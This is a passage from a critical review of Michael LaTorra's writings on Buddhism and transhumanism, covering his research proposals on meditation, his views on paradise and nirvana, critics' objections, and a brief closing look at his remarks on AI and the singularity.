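For Level C he relied on other people's findings. Eugene d'Aquili and Andrew Newberg had reported more activity in the frontal lobes during meditation and prayer, and less in part of the parietal lobe. Scott Atran speculated that this might explain the mystic's sense of a boundless universe merged with a self that has no physical limits. LaTorra also mentioned a reported link between one gene and a trait called "self-transcendence", but he noted that the correlation was under 1% and thought it too early to speculate.

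He proposed two kinds of study. In retrospective studies, researchers would collect accounts of past experiences and look for physical causes in the circumstances: patterns of light, sound and motion, magnetic fields, diet, disease and drugs. They would also ask about after-effects on balance, mood and sexual desire. In prospective studies, they would survey people who practise different kinds of meditation and prayer, scan their brains during practice, and follow their health and social lives over the long term. They would also stimulate volunteers' temporal lobes under controlled conditions to see whether this could cause such experiences.

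The prospective studies are a much better idea than the retrospective ones, which depend on memory. LaTorra himself quoted a long list of the ways memory fails, including people's certainty that they saw things they had only imagined. And even if many people had been fasting before their visions, a researcher would still need to know how often people fast and see nothing. LaTorra's protocols are short lists without sample sizes or predicted results, and he left the details to other investigators.

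LaTorra wrote that meditation works without any religious belief, but he conceded that most people are uncomfortable keeping it up for long without "some kind of broad explanatory structure". If so, doctrine affects who practises and for how many years. That weakens the case for ignoring it, and a study of long-term meditators would have to account for it.

### Paradise and heaven

LaTorra explained most fully how technology and awakening fit together in "Where Is Heaven?", the 2014 talk in which he also presented Adi Da's teaching. Giulio Prisco, in an article on the Mormon Transhumanist Association's website, wrote that LaTorra gave the talk at that association's conference, but the IEET's notice says it was at Transhuman Visions, a conference on religion and transhumanism with fourteen speakers. The IEET is probably right, because LaTorra opened by thanking the institute and spoke of his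 listeners as San Francisco Bay Area residents. Mormon volunteers helped at the event, which may explain the confusion.

LaTorra called transhumanism a form of meliorism, the belief that human effort can improve the world. He also called it "satisficing", which means looking for something good enough instead of the best. In his view, technology could therefore build a paradise, meaning "a really nice place", and then a nicer one, but not heaven, which he defined as the ultimate place, where everything is perfect.

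He supported this with traditional Buddhist cosmology, which has 31 planes of existence. Eleven belong to the realm of the senses, and human beings live just above the four worst. Above the sense planes are sixteen planes of finer matter, and then four of pure mind. He compared moving up to the better sense planes to having more money, because a larger share of one's experiences would be pleasant. Beings on the highest planes live for up to 80,000 great eons, but they still die and are reborn elsewhere. The Buddha's goal, nirvana, lies outside all 31 planes, so no improvement in living conditions amounts to reaching it.

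Much of LaTorra's argument follows from his definitions. He said he was defining heaven "quite arbitrarily", and if heaven is by definition beyond anything that conditions can produce, engineers can't produce it. A transhumanist who doubts that nirvana exists would not see this as a loss, but could still accept his more modest point that a very long and comfortable life might remain unsatisfying.

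He was inconsistent about how much Buddhists need technology. Early in the talk he called transhumanism "a necessary precondition" and said Buddhism mandates it. By the end he said only that it was helpful. The weaker claim is more plausible, since Buddhists believe the Buddha awakened some 2,500 years ago without modern technology.

Two members of the audience thought combining Buddhism and transhumanism made no sense. One said that transhumanists revel in the material world while Buddhists consider it an illusion. LaTorra called this a common misconception. He said that the world really exists but most people perceive it wrongly, which is why the word usually translated as "enlightenment" literally means "awakening". This answers the charge of contradiction well, because a person can improve a real world while learning to see it more accurately.

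The other objector asked how Buddhism could be reconciled with the wish of people like the futurist Ray Kurzweil to live forever in the body. LaTorra, who as a priest had watched people struggle to find time for practice, answered that even a weekend retreat costs money and is hard to arrange. In the world he imagined, with long lives and plenty of everything, going on a three-month retreat "would just be deciding to do it".

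When LaTorra was asked about living forever himself, he replied, "We already do," meaning that people are reborn. He had little interest in keeping his present body and asked whether he could get a better one. He joked to an interviewer from the magazine Ozy that for the Buddha "coming back over and over again is a pain in the neck." Cannon quotes this remark and understood him to mean that a longer life gives a person more time to meet the right guru and reach enlightenment.

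That argument is missing a step, because if people are reborn until they awaken, a longer life doesn't add to the total time they have. It could help them avoid an interruption, since someone who dies loses their teacher and most of what they have learned. But LaTorra told the same audience that remembering past lives isn't essential, and he didn't explain what a person loses by starting again.

There is also a traditional Buddhist reason to worry about paradise. Many Buddhist teachers consider a human life better for practice than a god's, because gods are too comfortable to seek liberation. LaTorra's transhumanist world would bring people closer to that situation by removing the obstacles to a three-month retreat, and perhaps also the unhappiness that makes people want to go on one. He didn't address this in the talk.

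### Covering the earth and covering the feet

The following year LaTorra (2015) wrote *What is Buddhist transhumanism?*, an introduction to the subject for the journal Theology and Science. He described a movement with shared goals and little institutional structure that uses science and technology to pursue the old Buddhist aims of reducing suffering and reaching awakening.

According to Prisco's summary for the Mormon Transhumanist Association, part of LaTorra's case was that nothing in the Buddha's teaching forbids this. That is weak support by itself, since brain implants did not exist in the Buddha's time and he had no reason to forbid them. The better argument is that Buddhists and transhumanists both want to reduce suffering. LaTorra illustrated it with an old Buddhist saying that advises anyone who wants to walk in comfort to wear shoes rather than cover the earth. The shoes stand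 for training the mind, and covering the earth stands for changing the world. He wrote that many transhumanists would rather cover the earth, while Buddhist transhumanists would give everyone shoes and also make large areas soft enough to walk on barefoot.

The original saying is an argument against covering the earth, because someone with good shoes doesn't need soft ground. LaTorra's version makes sense only if many people will never have good shoes. That seems likely, since most people don't meditate and few of those who do get as far as the masters. Painkillers and cures for disease would therefore help people whom Buddhist training doesn't reach.

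LaTorra also discussed the fear that nirvana means annihilation. He said the Buddha usually described nirvana in negative terms, such as not mortal and not suffering, and that this implies something positive appears once the negatives are gone. Prisco, a sympathetic reader who wanted to keep his individual awareness, found this "rather vague".

The article also credits the American mystic Franklin Merrell-Wolff with the first use of the word "transhumanism", in a book written in 1939 but not published until 1973. Brady (2023), in *Ethics of Enhancement*, likewise says that Merrell-Wolff invented the concept in the 1930s, and cites LaTorra's article on how the biologist Julian Huxley gave the word its modern meaning in 1957. However, the passage that Prisco quotes contains only "transhuman", Merrell-Wolff's word for a consciousness outside time, and has nothing to do with technology.

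### Contentment first

LaTorra (2022) returned to the subject in *Pre-original Buddhism and the transhumanist imperative*, part of the collection *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*. He wrote that both movements seek to reduce suffering and increase happiness, "by degrees and even ultimately". This sounds more ambitious than the 2014 talk, although a movement can seek an ultimate end without being able to reach it through technology.

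The theologian Ted Peters, one of the book's editors, interviewed him about the chapter for *Religious Transhumanism 7* (Patheos, 2023). Peters called the book "hot off the press", so the interview probably dates from 2022. LaTorra told him that technology could help with "the early and intermediate stages" of Buddhist practice. Those stages produce equanimity, or contentment, and the higher practices build on it. Monks live together and share chores partly to free time for meditation and study. LaTorra argued that ordinary people could have the same freedom if technology provided wealth without work and health without worry.

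They would still need teachers who had "actually attained to the higher stages of practice". In 2005 he had hoped that science would save students from having to trust a master. He now treated masters as essential again, but did not explain how a student could recognise a real one.

He was still interested in fitting practice to the individual. He said that people respond differently to meditation, as they do to drugs, and that meditation sometimes backfires. He mentioned research on this by Willoughby Britton, a psychiatry professor at Brown University who also meditates. Better knowledge of the brain could show which kind of meditation suits a person, or whether they should avoid it altogether. This is his most practical proposal, because it could help people even if nobody became enlightened.

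Some transhumanists had dreamed of an "Enlightenment Machine" that would turn anyone into a Buddha. LaTorra doubted that it was possible but told Patheos that a working demonstration would change his mind. It is unclear what would count as one. In 2005 he had described enlightenment as simple awareness containing no special information, so people couldn't prove they were enlightened by answering questions. Brain scans could show that the machine's users resembled experienced meditators, but this would be convincing only if the meditators were enlightened.

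He told people who oppose enhancement that transhumanism was "an offering, not an imposition". He argued that nobody makes the Amish use tractors, and nobody should have to accept technology in their body or brain. Brady is less confident that people would remain free to refuse. Governments could use moral enhancement on dissidents, employers could require implants, and parents or schools could start with children. The Amish are also an unusually favourable example, because they refuse tractors as a community, while a person competing for a job against enhanced applicants would have to refuse alone.

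### Does transhumanism feed attachment?

Peters closed with the objection that Buddhists try to end suffering by letting go of attachment, while transhumanists seem to want to use technology to stay attached to life forever. He asked which a Buddhist transhumanist would prefer. Patheos published no reply from LaTorra, but his other statements suggest parts of one.

LaTorra had already admitted much of the contrast, telling Peters that Buddhists seek contentment by renouncing desire and transhumanists by fulfilling it completely. But he had argued in 2014 that fulfilment doesn't last. A long-awaited experience, he said, either disappoints or turns out to be wonderful, "and then it's over". Ross (2019) makes the same point against transhumanists in general in the doctoral dissertation *Transhumanism*, arguing that people who get more pleasure want still more, so they never have enough. If that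 is right, abundance won't produce the contentment that LaTorra needed as a foundation.

He could have replied that technology helps by saving people time and keeping them well, whether or not it satisfies their desires. The comparison with monks only partly supports this. Monks have time to meditate because they share the work and have agreed to want very little. Technology could do the work, but people would have to learn to want less some other way, which for LaTorra presumably meant Buddhist practice. Technology and practice would then have to develop together, instead of technology coming first.

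The objection also applies to wanting to live for a very long time. In an undated passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, LaTorra said he did not want to continue forever "unchanged". He wanted to grow and "become much more than I am now", so he was not clinging to himself exactly as he was. But Buddhism teaches that craving to become something is one of the causes of suffering, and Brady warns that people who live for thousands of years may still have that craving.

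Brady proposes judging enhancement by its motive. Buddhists should ask whether they want it to relieve suffering, their own or other people's, or to be better than others or than their present selves. LaTorra's wish to become "much more" seems to fail this test. But so would much of Buddhism, since people usually take up the practice to become wiser or kinder. Brady concludes that a person can be both a Buddhist and a transhumanist, "with qualifications".

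Ross thinks the combination fails. Buddhists analyse a person into five changing processes (form, sensation, thought, impulse and consciousness) to show that there is no permanent self among them. Ross argues that Hughes and LaTorra treat these processes as parts to assemble into a better, enlightened self, and that doing so would strengthen the original cause of suffering, the belief in a self.

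Most of Ross's evidence comes from Hughes, whose idea of the "cyborg Buddha" is the main target. The criticism does fit one line in "Trans-Spirit", where LaTorra hoped that people would one day monitor, manipulate and manage the mechanisms of consciousness. It fits his later position less well, because by 2014 he had said that technology could not deliver awakening. The criticism may also apply to meditation, which changes the brain and is meant to make people more compassionate, yet few Buddhists think meditation therefore strengthens the illusion of a self. Ross would need to show why a drug or an implant with the same effect is different.

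### Is meditation a tool?

In September 2014 the journal that had published "Trans-Spirit" ran a Zen critique of it by Woody Evans, a university librarian. In *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha*, Evans (2014) quoted LaTorra's plan to induce spiritual experiences at will and complained that for transhumanists meditation was "just another bit of kit". He argued that zazen has no purpose beyond itself. In the Soto school, people sit without seeking to gain anything, and Dogen wrote of a practice that "does not seek to make a buddha". Zen is about being fully human now, while transhumanists look forward to what people will become.

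LaTorra agreed with more of this than Evans acknowledged. In the same 2005 paper, he quoted Dogen to argue that sitting is already enlightenment, and he warned against greed for special experiences. But this makes his research programme harder to understand, because if sitting is already enlightenment, inducing an unusual state of mind brings nobody closer to it. He could still value such states for their effects on health or happiness, or for what they reveal about the brain, but those reasons have little to do with awakening as he defined it.

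The argument about free time is much less vulnerable to this criticism. A person who meditates without a goal still needs a place to sit and an hour to spare, and technology can help with both. There is no sign that LaTorra replied to Evans, but he had already made this argument in the Bay Area earlier that year.

Evans also generalized too quickly from Zen to Buddhism as a whole when he concluded that "Buddhism is not transhumanist", though he had first allowed that the two "may not be incompatible". The Buddha taught a path to the end of suffering, and many Buddhists follow it for that purpose.

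Jundo, another Zen priest, took a position between LaTorra's and Evans's. In *Zen and Transhumanism*, a 2021 post on the forum of Treeleaf, the Zen community he founded, he agreed with Evans that zazen should not be used as a tool. But after sitting, he wrote, people can get up and find a cure for a disease. He also expected technology to partly replace zazen by letting people experience emptiness "more easily at the push of a button", though they would still have to work the insight into their lives over time. On this he was more optimistic than LaTorra, who doubted that a machine could make a Buddha, although giving someone a glimpse of emptiness is a much smaller task.

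### The singularity and AI

LaTorra wrote most directly about artificial intelligence in his messages to the Extropian list in May 2000. He explained the singularity to a newcomer and wanted to restrain AIs until people could merge with them. He didn't return to that worry in "Trans-Spirit", in the 2014 talk or in the interview with Peters. In the talk, he described machines only as labour, "doing most of the work" while people were creative or went on retreat. He didn't say how intelligent the machines would have to be or who would own them.

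In the interview he predicted a new Axial Age. The philosopher Karl Jaspers gave that name to the period from about 900 to 300 BCE, when many of the world's religious and philosophical traditions, including Buddhism, took shape. LaTorra expected transhumanism, perhaps under another name, to help shape the next one. He said that computers had only begun to have radical effects on people, and that transhumanists were "inspiring and guiding" this future. Peters then brought up the singularity, asking whether the arrival of a posthuman superintelligence, which LaTorra had not mentioned, would count as an Axial leap.

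LaTorra was still following AI in the summer of 2024, when he posted links on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog to articles about manipulating chatbots, the electricity that data centres use, and a Chinese hospital with AI doctors (LaTorra, 2024). He also linked to Cannon's announcement of a chatbot trained on Cannon's writings. The posts consist almost entirely of quotations from the articles, so they indicate what he was reading but not what he thought about AI or its dangers.
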